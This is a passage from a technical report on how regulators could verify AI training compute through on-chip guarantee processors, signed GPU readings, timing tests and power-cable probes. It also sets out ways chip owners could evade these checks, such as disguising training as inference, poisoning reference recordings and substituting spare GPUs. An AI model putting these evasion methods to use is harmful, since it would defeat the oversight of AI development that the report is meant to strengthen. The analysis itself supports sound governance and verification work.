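1. The host computer or another AI chip sends data or instructions.
2. They enter a buffer, a small holding memory that the guarantee processor can read.
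3. The guarantee processor records what the rules require, such as the sender and the amount of data.
4. The AI chip receives the data and does the calculation.
5. The results leave through the interlock, which can encrypt them and add a cryptographic check, so that the guarantee processor at the other end knows where they came from.

The guarantee processor can treat the AI chip as a black box, because it controls what enters and leaves the chip. This should make the design easier to adapt to new chips, and chip firms would have to disclose less. Controlling this traffic would also let the processor block forbidden work and pass records between chips.

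A device in this position has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, another 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all the memory traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much routing everything through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. An easier version of the interlock would read the buffer without encrypting anything.

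An interlock doesn't count operations by itself, since the arithmetic happens inside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting FLOP assumes that the interlock has an up-to-date figure, which it could get from performance counters, power use or the code the chip runs.

Code works well for counting the operations in a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations, or 1.1 × 10^12 for two square matrices with 8,192 rows each. If the processor has the matrix sizes, it can calculate the count without a sensor. If it uses performance counters instead, the new meter depends on the same readings it was supposed to improve on. It could still protect those readings better by collecting them inside the enclosure, away from the owner's software.

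### On the die, on the board or in the network card

The best place to measure arithmetic is probably on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the AI chip's circuits. An attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the silicon. The factory would also make the meter as part of the chip, so nobody could divert chips before they had one. But only the chip's designer can add the meter, and redesigning a chip takes years. Outsiders would also have to audit a meter inside a secret design, although Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the meter's circuit separate and publishing its design.

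New firmware could turn a processor core already on existing GPUs into a basic guarantee processor. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some have full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. NVIDIA would have to sign the firmware, and auditors would find it harder to check than firmware on a dedicated, open processor.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues favoured a separate chip on the circuit board because it would be easier to audit than a block inside a proprietary GPU, and manufacturers could use the same part with different AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that one guarantee processor could serve several AI chips in a shared enclosure. But someone could obtain AI chips before the factory attaches the processor, or separate the two later. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing them cryptographically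 so that the AI chip will not run without its own guarantee processor, though this would require changing the AI chip itself.

A board-level device need not be on the data path. Some servers have a plug-in management module that already receives power readings, and replacing it would be fairly easy. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could more easily feed the replacement false data. For the device to take its own precise power measurements, an operator might have to fit an extra part called an interposer between each chip and its power supply, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A large data centre would need thousands of interposers.

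Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects a machine to the rest of the cluster, the most promising place for an outside group to start. Data from other machines already passes through it, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Buyers can sometimes choose a different supplier. For example, Amazon fits its own cards in its version of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Amazon also uses network cards as a security boundary between customers, so the general idea has commercial precedent.

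However, the network card can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same NVL72 rack, which passes through separate NVLink switches. That matters less for the largest runs. At 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, one rack would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a developer who wanted to finish much sooner would have to connect many racks through their network cards. The card could detect those connections, but the FLOP count would still have to come from another source.

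The card can read the GPU's memory through PCIe, which might help, but a sophisticated attacker could perhaps fake what it reads. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

For the EU's purposes, a simple counter on the die looks like the better meter, with the network card used to identify which chips worked together. But operators could add a network-card meter to machines they already own.

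### A valid signature on a wrong number

The main objection to all of these designs, as to any signed reading, is that the signature doesn't show that the sensor counted correctly. A counter that missed every second operation would produce a correctly signed figure that was 50% too low.

Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious answer is to rely on the developer's software instead of the sensor. The software would declare each operation as the chip performs it, for example that it had multiplied one block of data by another and stored the result in a third. The guarantee processor would then recalculate a random part of the result and compare it with what the chip produced. If the declarations are accurate, adding up the operations gives the FLOP count, and the performance counters serve as a cross-check.

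Matrix multiplication suits this method because the processor can check any single number in the result without calculating the others. If a share f of the numbers is wrong and the processor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the numbers were wrong, 300 checks would find an error about 95% of the time. For the 8,192-row matrices, each check takes about 16,000 operations, so 300 checks take about five million. The full multiplication takes 220,000 times as many. The processor needs a secure source of random numbers so that the AI chip cannot predict which numbers it will check.

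Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor that could keep up with one of the 192 blocks of arithmetic units on a Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA's generation after the H100. That is about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power, although they think less could work.

Recalculation can show that the chip did what the developer declared, but not that it did nothing else, and an owner who wants a low count would omit operations rather than declare false ones. The interlock helps because the chips in a large hidden run would have to exchange results, and the guarantee processor would observe data that no declared operation explained. It could also check the chip's memory for unexplained changes, if those readings are reliable. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify the whole record if only the network traffic were trustworthy. Random checks therefore answer part of the objection, and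 the rest depends on how much of the chip's activity the guarantee processor can observe directly.

The guarantee processor may itself be untrustworthy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip is free of supply-chain sabotage, so rival states should avoid any system in which both must trust the same chip. Cankaya would instead attach simple devices to network cables, have separately made processors repeat the checks, and audit random samples of the work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state that helped design a flexHEG could plant subtle weaknesses, and that protecting against these with confidence may be very difficult.

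Cankaya also doubts that total training FLOP would reveal enough about covert AI development, because it provides little evidence of compliance with rules such as a ban on unapproved models. This is a fair criticism of using a FLOP meter as the basis for a broad treaty, but it applies less to a law like the AI Act, which sets its threshold in FLOP. It is also easier for a regulator and companies to trust the supply chain than for two hostile governments to do so.

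### What exists in late 2026

Many of the parts are ordinary products. Computers already contain cryptographic modules and memory that keeps its contents without power, and OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for security processors. O'Gara and colleagues would want engineers to test such parts again, since a meter that could keep a company from a very valuable model would attract much stronger attacks than they face now.

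The complete meter is much less developed. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip compute metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The interlock and the automatic checking of declared operations also exist only as designs, as far as published work shows.

There have been partial prototypes. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and was not intended to meet all their security requirements. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that took high-resolution power measurements, though this was much more limited than an interlock that controls everything entering the chip.

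Money for further development came mainly from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in expected grants to companies and universities. The largest recommendation, $1.23 million, was for the engineering firm Amodo Design.

Amodo Design later hosted the GPU for one of the few physical experiments in this area. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training. However, the model had only 168 million parameters, and the system checked whether the chip was doing what its operator had declared but did not count operations. The probe could not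 have measured total energy either, because it responds to changes in current and does not measure voltage.

Work on network devices is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a cluster. The design is "conceptual for now", although suppliers already sell FPGA network cards and the optical splitters that copy a signal from a cable. The equipment would give evidence of what a cluster had processed, but someone would still have to work out the computation behind that data to get a FLOP count.

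Petrie and Aarne had hoped for a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2025, they estimated that it would take two to four years if the system was easy to integrate with existing hardware, and longer if chip designers had to build it into new products.

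## The case for signing existing readings and checking them from outside

A regulator who doesn't trust the owner's software but can't wait for a new on-chip meter could use the chip's security hardware to sign readings from existing sensors. Measurements from outside the chip, such as those from a meter on its power cable, would give some evidence that the signed readings were accurate.

### Three protections for a reading

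To use their training classifier against a chip's owner, Rahman and Tajdari say, a regulator would need three protections:

- A protected read path. The monitoring program has to take its readings from a source that the owner cannot alter, such as firmware that secure boot has checked. Otherwise the owner's software could simply return invented values.
- A signed channel. The chip signs the readings with a key built into its hardware and includes the verifier's nonce. The owner then cannot substitute readings from a permitted job, whether new or old.
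- Verified monitoring software. Attestation has to cover the monitoring program and the classifier inside it, because an owner could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

The same protected firmware should take the reading and sign it. A nonce shows that the chip signed a message recently, but not that it took the reading recently. If the owner's software could pass last month's power figures to the part of the chip that signs, the chip would sign them with today's nonce, and the signature would be valid.

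The regulator could simplify the software requirement by running the classifier on its own computers. The owner could then neither replace the classifier nor study it to design better disguises, but the regulator would receive the readings themselves instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### What NVIDIA's confidential computing attests

The H100 already has much of the necessary security hardware. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each GPU has a key fused into it. A "root of trust" on the die, on which all the other security depends, uses this key to establish the GPU's identity. Secure boot then accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset.

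Confidential computing also needs a CPU that can isolate a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company. The virtual machine encrypts its data before passing it to the GPU, which decrypts it inside its own memory. Before sending anything confidential, the virtual machine should request attestation from the GPU. Successful attestation means that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. It doesn't measure usage, so a GPU that has been idle for a year could pass the same check as one that has just finished a large training run.

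A verifier also can't simply add the performance counters to that check, because no mode on the H100 offers both the counters and a successful confidential-computing attestation. NVIDIA lists three modes. In CC-Off, none of the confidential computing features are active. In CC-On, all of them are, but NVIDIA disables every performance counter to prevent side-channel attacks, in which someone works out secrets from indirect signs such as a chip's activity. CC-DevTools lets programmers use NVIDIA's tools to find out why their code is slow, but a GPU started in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

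In April 2026, Ansari considered the main limitation of NVIDIA's system to be its lack of support for work on several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a newer mode, Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine controls a group of GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Profiling tools don't work in this mode either, and it covers only one server, while a large training run uses thousands.

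NVIDIA's description of CC-On mentions restrictions only on performance counters, so slower readings such as power and temperature, which Rahman and Tajdari use, may not be restricted. Those readings would still need a signature.

The conflict between confidentiality and metering looks solvable. Counter values read every few milliseconds could reveal a lot about a customer's model, but a monthly total would reveal far less. Firmware could hide the counters from the host computer and release only a signed total. NVIDIA would have to write that firmware, because the GPU won't run anyone else's. Customers might also accept leaving confidential mode on all the time, since NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown for steady inference on its newer Blackwell Ultra chips.

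### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the assumption that a verifier can trust neither the host computer nor the GPU. They point out that NVIDIA's firmware is closed-source. Outside researchers had to reverse-engineer the confidential computing system before they could describe it in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Monfared and colleagues therefore ignore the chip's reports altogether. They give the GPU a task, check the answer and time how long it takes, on the principle that a busy chip will answer late. They built four tests:

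- In the hash puzzle, the GPU tries one input after another until a scrambling function produces a number below a target. Bitcoin mining works in a similar way, but this function also needs a lot of memory.
- In the delay test, the GPU repeatedly squares a very large number. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processor cores cannot shorten the calculation.
- In the matrix puzzle, the GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores.
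- In the memory test, the verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory, then at an unpredictable moment requests a calculation that depends on it. If the owner has moved the block to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe connection.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and delay tests on a T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix and memory tests on an H100. The answers to the hash and matrix puzzles came back later when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models delayed them more. Competing work also affected the results of the delay test.

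The memory test gave the clearest result. On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when a 60-gigabyte block was in the host's memory. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, needed so much memory that part of the block spilled out of the GPU, causing a visible delay.

Hash puzzles take longer to give a reliable result because their solving times depend on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, so the relative standard error of the average over n puzzles is about 1/√n. A verifier would have to average about 400 solutions to detect a 10% slowdown with a margin of two standard errors. Times in the delay test varied far less.

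A late answer is evidence that something else was using the GPU at that moment. It doesn't show whether the other job was training, or what the chip was doing an hour earlier. The competing jobs in these experiments were running models, not training them. An owner could also pause a hidden job while the GPU solved a puzzle. Pausing works less well against the memory test, because moving 60 gigabytes back into place takes time.

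Another GPU could also solve the puzzles in place of the one being tested. Monfared and colleagues propose a numerical fingerprint that identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip, and they accept that an identical GPU might do the work. This is a weakness for a usage audit, since one spare H100 could solve puzzles on behalf of several busy ones. The verifier could respond by testing all the chips at once.

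Running the three puzzles continuously in ten-minute trials also increased power and memory use and noticeably slowed the language model that shared the GPU. The memory test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power and speed. However, its block would fill three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, so it suits a chip that is supposed to be idle, not one in normal service. Monfared and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for a late answer or measured how often the tests would be wrong.

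### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can also measure the electricity going into the chip, without modifying the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. If the auditor owns the probe, its signal never passes through the chip owner's software.

The researchers made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training. A random forest first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on language models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper recorder might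 be enough.

Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in one of four ways. For each disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp tested one classifier trained only on the undisguised recordings and another also trained on the other three disguises.

| Disguise | Detected without disguises in the training data | Detected after learning from the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the parameter update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
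| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its parameter update is short and easy to hide among inference. The extra rule looks for the brief, deep drop in current during that update. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after finding this weakness, so it is less certain to work against new ways of hiding training. LoRA also limits what a developer can change in a model, so it is an unlikely way to train a frontier model from scratch.

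The software in Kimpson's probe experiment learned only from reference recordings of permitted work on the operator's own GPU, so it didn't need to anticipate disguises. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in periods of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, checking 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too few for a reliable estimate.

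However, the operator can attack the reference recording by running training while the verifier is recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of the permitted recordings exceeded. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold made training just over 5% of the set and pushed the threshold up. The check then missed every window of one kind of hidden training, in which training and inference shared the GPU. At five seconds a window, the operator would need to run only 90 seconds of training during the recording. Nothing would look wrong afterwards, because the higher threshold also produced fewer false alarms. Testing the check with ordinary training would not reveal the problem either, since it still flagged more than 99% of those windows.

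If the verifier forgets to include a permitted activity in the reference, the error is usually easier to notice. For example, when the reference had no idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle.

### Metering a whole data centre

Clamping a probe to every GPU would be a large undertaking, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks at what a meter could detect where electricity enters the building. The chips in a large training run all calculate at the same time, then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Total power rises and falls with the cycle. Its frequency drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the method looks for the most likely path of the frequency over time instead of assuming it is fixed.

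In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second. Of eight evasion strategies, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method over five minutes, hiding training in up to 73% of periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the variation also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

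The figures are promising, but all the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre. In a real one, the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter might smooth out the rhythm. Other work with a regular cycle would also set off the alarm.

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson and colleagues' study of A100s, the work behind the figure of 1.16 for computation that a perfect power meter could not rule out, shows why. In simplified form, their energy limit is

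hidden work ≤ (h × (e₁ − e₀) + b) / c

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity taken up by declared work, and e₁ and e₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation. The uncertainty about power used for anything other than computing is b, and c is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. With h at 0.42 and energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the limit is

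(0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The operator runs the declared work with as few resources as possible, but the verifier has to allow for the case where that work needs more. The operator can use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining 58% of the machine's time. In a number format that runs twice as fast, this again allows hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format.

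A verifier could narrow the gap between e₁ and e₀ by running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy. If the remaining uncertainty were 0.05 picojoules, as Kimpson and colleagues assume, the worst case would fall to 0.34. But energy per operation also depends on voltage, which changes with the clock speed, so the worst case would stay at about 1 if the verifier didn't know the clock speed.

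A signed reading would be most useful here, because the power meter cannot measure the clock speed but the chip could report it with a signature. Kimpson and colleagues list this as one of three possible solutions, along with fixing the clock speed by policy and detecting it with an antenna, and consider none of them ready. With further assumptions about the kind of work an operator would hide and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059, or about 6% of the machine's capacity. They present this result as a case study, since a different kind of hidden work could use less energy.

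The meter would in turn help check the chip's signed power reading. An owner who forged a full set of readings would have to invent a job that drew the same power at the same times as the real one. That makes forgery harder, but the meter gives little direct evidence about the other readings, such as memory use.

### Layers and designs

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues group measurements like these into six layers. Three involve hardware, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent" and think a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

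Baker and colleagues describe an on-chip layer that uses secure boot and confidential computing to produce signed records of what a chip has run. This layer gives the most direct view of the work, but because the same chip does the work and checks it, improving security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. They expect that people could hack the security features in current chips.

The other two hardware layers use separate devices, which the parties can design for security and add to existing machines. Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier checks whether that traffic fits the declared work. Analogue sensors measure quantities such as power. The verifier uses these readings, along with a partial rerun of the declared work on computers it trusts, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that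 appears to have taken place. Neither layer is ready, and Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around them until much more research and testing is done.

Ansari compares three designs for a meter on or beside the chip. The first, proposed by Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance of work and shuts off some of the chip's circuits when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no sealed enclosure protects them. The second design puts a guarantee processor inside an enclosure, which makes it easier to protect, but the whole system fails if an attacker gets past it. The third adapts the existing counters and is the cheapest and weakest option.

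Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, but it assigns each setting a different design instead of using several on the same chip. Signed readings with outside checks would suit the cases in between, such as a company that owns its chips and wants to avoid being caught cheating.

### Are the checks independent?

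Suppose two checks each miss 10% of hidden training runs. Together they will miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the same runs evade both.

A signed reading and an outside probe seem to be independent checks against tampering. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports, but that doesn't change the current the probe measures in the cable. Two signed readings from one chip lack this independence because they rely on the same key and firmware. A flaw in that firmware could also affect every chip of the same generation.

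The checks overlap much more when work is disguised. NVML's power reading and a current probe measure nearly the same thing, and a program that makes training resemble inference changes both. LoRA training mixed with inference was the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which caught 43% of it in the worst case. It was also the hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier before they added their extra rule. That rule worked because the probe sampled fast enough to detect a brief drop in current, which readings once a second could easily miss. A network tap should add more because it records data exchanged between chips rather than another effect of the same calculation.

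The evidence is less independent than one might expect from the number of studies. Both probe experiments used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, and Kimpson adapted the measurements that Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen for their classifier. The experiments' agreement would be more persuasive if they had used different GPUs and separately designed methods.

All the checks on chips and data centres also require the verifier to know where the chips are, so a developer with an undeclared cluster would avoid them all. Electricity records might help to find such a cluster, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. A utility would notice that load but could not tell from its size that it came from AI. The owner could also generate power on site. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about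 29 days.

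## Can a chip's readings be turned into an amount of training compute?

The estimate of 29 days assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak rate, and a slightly lower share would change the result. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, train one model for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. At 40% of peak, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2.59 × 10^6 s × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

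At 35%, the total is 9.1 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The run crosses the threshold at 38.6%. So even if the operator passed on every reading unaltered, a regulator would need to know the share of peak to within about a percentage point to classify this run correctly.

### What each reading measures

Several readings look like that share, but most of them measure how long some part of the chip was busy.

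- **GPU utilisation** is the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running, according to Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a guide for operators of computing clusters. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication.
- **SM activity** covers the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of arithmetic units that make up a GPU. An A100 has 108 of them. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the documentation for DCGM, defines this reading as the share of time in which a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the multiprocessors. A group that is only waiting for data from memory counts as active.
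- **Tensor activity** is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors worked at full speed or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. For a total this doesn't matter, because the amount of arithmetic is the same.
- **Instruction readings** give similar percentages for the chip's other arithmetic units, with separate figures for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.
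- **Power draw** is the number of watts that the whole circuit board uses. NVML also has a counter that adds up the energy used, in thousandths of a joule.

None of these readings is a count of operations. Hopper and later chips keep running totals of activity, but NVML returns only percentages calculated from two samples. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues note in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026) that users can't retrieve the raw counter values.

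### Full utilisation with little arithmetic

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) shows how poorly utilisation can reflect the amount of arithmetic a chip does. Enskat and Wiesner trained language models on six types of GPU, in almost 3,000 runs, and varied the batch size, the number of text samples the chip processes together. With a batch of one, the chip does little arithmetic with each model parameter it fetches from memory, and it does more as the batch grows.

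AMD's software reported 100% utilisation for the MI210, a data-centre GPU, at every batch size. The chip achieved 1.2% of its peak rate of 1.81 × 10^14 FLOP/s with a batch of one and 44.3% with a batch of 128. A day at 100% utilisation could therefore mean 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP or 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP. The software takes the utilisation figure from a counter that works as an on/off flag, so any sustained training gives 100%.

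Utilisation on the NVIDIA chips was more informative, but still misleading. With a batch of one, it was 40% to 55%, while every chip was below 1% of its peak. It levelled off near 90% with larger batches, but the chips achieved only 15% to 36% of peak with a batch of 128.

A regulator who used utilisation as U in the hardware formula would overestimate the MI210's work by a factor of 2.3 at the largest batch size and by a factor of more than 80 at the smallest. The smaller error is more relevant to large training runs, which normally keep the arithmetic units busy, but it is still far too large for a legal threshold.

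### From tensor activity to operations

Tensor activity is a better starting point. Matrix multiplication accounts for almost all the arithmetic in AI training, and Erben and colleagues consider the rest small enough to ignore. If the format of the numbers is known, the conversion is

C = A × F × K × T

where A is tensor activity, F is the clock speed in cycles per second, K is the number of operations that the tensor cores perform per cycle at full rate, and T is the time in seconds. The regulator would apply the formula to each interval between readings and add up the results.

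A common shortcut is to multiply tensor activity by the chip's advertised peak rate, which assumes that the chip runs at its advertised clock speed. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, an A100 running a test program performed about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second at about 93% tensor activity. The shortcut would give 290 trillion (93% of the advertised peak of 312 trillion), which is about 15% too high, possibly because the chip ran below its advertised clock speed. In the 10,000-chip example, an overestimate of that size would turn 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP into 1.04 × 10^25.

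Wassermann and colleagues tested NVML's newer readings on H100s at RWTH Aachen University. They ran scientific programs and compared two measures of multiprocessor activity with results from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler. The raw readings differed from the profiler's by 28 and 9 percentage points on average, and by 2.3 and 1.0 points after a correction.

The raw differences were large partly because the two tools measure different things. NVML averages over the whole interval, including the time between kernels, while the corrected figure covers only the time kernels were running. In one worked example, a chip ran kernels for 60% of the time and NVML reported 30% activity, which the correction raised to 44%. A regulator adding up a month's work would want the average to include idle time.

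The other cause matters more when estimating total compute. These readings are shares of clock cycles, and a GPU slows its clock when it is idle, so a share of cycles is not a share of time. Correcting for this requires clock-speed readings from the same period. Operators could avoid the problem by holding the clock speed constant, but that uses more energy or slows the work.

Wassermann and colleagues noticed that tensor activity also seems to depend on the clock, but they did not check it against the profiler. Tensor activity is therefore less well tested than the two readings they corrected, although it would be the most useful for estimating training compute. A study using AI training instead of scientific software would be valuable.

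### Power and energy

The errors of built-in power sensors are better known because operators have used these sensors for years. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and attached an external meter to some of those in their own laboratory. The error was usually within 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives a fixed margin of 5 watts. For any one card, the sensor's readings had an almost perfectly linear relationship to the external meter's, so an operator could correct the error by calibrating each card. Across thousands of cards the errors might largely cancel out, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

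They also found that the power sensor on the A100 and H100 missed three quarters of the running time, because it averaged power over 25 milliseconds but updated its reading only every 100 milliseconds. When the load on an A100 went up and down every 100 milliseconds, repeated measurements of the same work had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%. On the H100, the 25-millisecond window applies to the "instant" power reading, while the default reading is an average over one second.

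These gaps should matter much less for a month-long total than for a short experiment, because training steps are unlikely to stay synchronised with the sensor. The cumulative energy counter also removes the need to add up separate power samples. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used it as its main energy measure because one-second averages could not capture short bursts of work. However, Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation gives no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100.

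A regulator would still have to convert energy use into a number of operations. Enskat and Wiesner found that a chip's power rises roughly linearly with the share of its peak arithmetic rate that the chip achieves, as long as the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. They wanted to predict power from arithmetic, but a regulator would have to estimate arithmetic from power. This magnifies the errors because a chip uses a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic.

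On the A100, each extra percentage point of peak arithmetic throughput added about 4.5 watts. With a batch of 128, the chip averaged 307 watts and 28.1% of peak. A 5% sensor error would then be 15 watts, equivalent to 3.4 percentage points of peak, or 12% of the arithmetic done. The straight-line fit between power and throughput also missed the A100's power by 11% on average. At 307 watts, an error that large would throw off the arithmetic estimate by more than a quarter.

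Enskat and Wiesner reduced the average error to about 1% by fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size. But a regulator would have to get the format and batch size from the developer. They also measured the 1% error on the same runs they used to fit the lines. Each run used a single GPU, so the figure doesn't account for power used for communication between chips.

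Power readings are least useful for estimating compute when memory is the bottleneck. With a batch of one, the A100 drew 189 watts, about 60% as much as with the largest batch, while doing roughly one seventieth of the arithmetic. Energy readings can provide a rough check on a total calculated from tensor activity, but they would be a poor replacement for it.

### The cost of collecting the readings

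The 1,200% to 5,300% overhead that Rahman and Tajdari cite is for WAVE, a system that uses the Nsight Compute profiler to read counters for each kernel separately. NVIDIA did not design Nsight Compute for continuous monitoring.

A regulator who wants a monthly total doesn't need a separate reading for each kernel. DCGM also uses the chip's hardware counters, but averages them over an interval, one second by default. NVIDIA recommends it for continuous monitoring and describes its overhead as low, without giving a figure. So WAVE's high overhead comes from its level of detail and the profiler, not from performance counters in general.

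The V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, cannot measure multiprocessor and tensor activity at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them and estimates each for the periods when it was measuring the other. DCGM can also conflict with developers' profiling tools. To use one of these tools, an engineer has to pause DCGM's profiling on that machine, which leaves gaps in the record.

The newer NVML readings avoid most of these problems on Hopper and later chips. They come from totals that the chip updates continuously, so a short burst of work between two samples still affects the result. Wassermann and colleagues collected these readings once a minute for four weeks on a working cluster with 208 H100s, and observed no conflict with other profiling tools. That rate would produce 43,200 sets of readings per chip in 30 days. They did not report a figure for the slowdown either, but nothing in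 their account suggests one nearly as large as WAVE's.

| Reading | Main use for estimating compute | Main source of error | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Shows when a chip was in use | Can be 100% with almost no arithmetic | Ordinary NVML or AMD software |
| SM activity | Shows how much of the chip was in use | Includes time spent waiting for memory | DCGM, or NVML on newer chips |
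| Tensor activity | Gives operations, if the clock speed and number format are known | Wrong clock speed or format | DCGM, or NVML on newer chips |
| Energy | Provides a rough check on the total | Weak link between energy and arithmetic | Ordinary NVML |
| Counters for each kernel | Gives a detailed breakdown of the work | Slows the work being measured | Nsight Compute, at high cost |

### An upper bound from running time

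A regulator can also set an upper limit on training compute without measuring any arithmetic, because no chip can exceed its peak rate. For the 10,000 chips running for 30 days, the limit is

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2.59 × 10^6 s ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This requires only the number and type of chips and how long they ran, which a cloud company's billing records may already show.

If the limit falls below the threshold, a developer needs no operation counter to show that the run itself stayed below it. Even at its full theoretical rate, the example cluster would need at least 11.6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that total in 30 days would take at least 3,858 such chips. Under the former American threshold of 10^26 operations, the same calculation would be enough for the 30-day example, because its limit is below that threshold.

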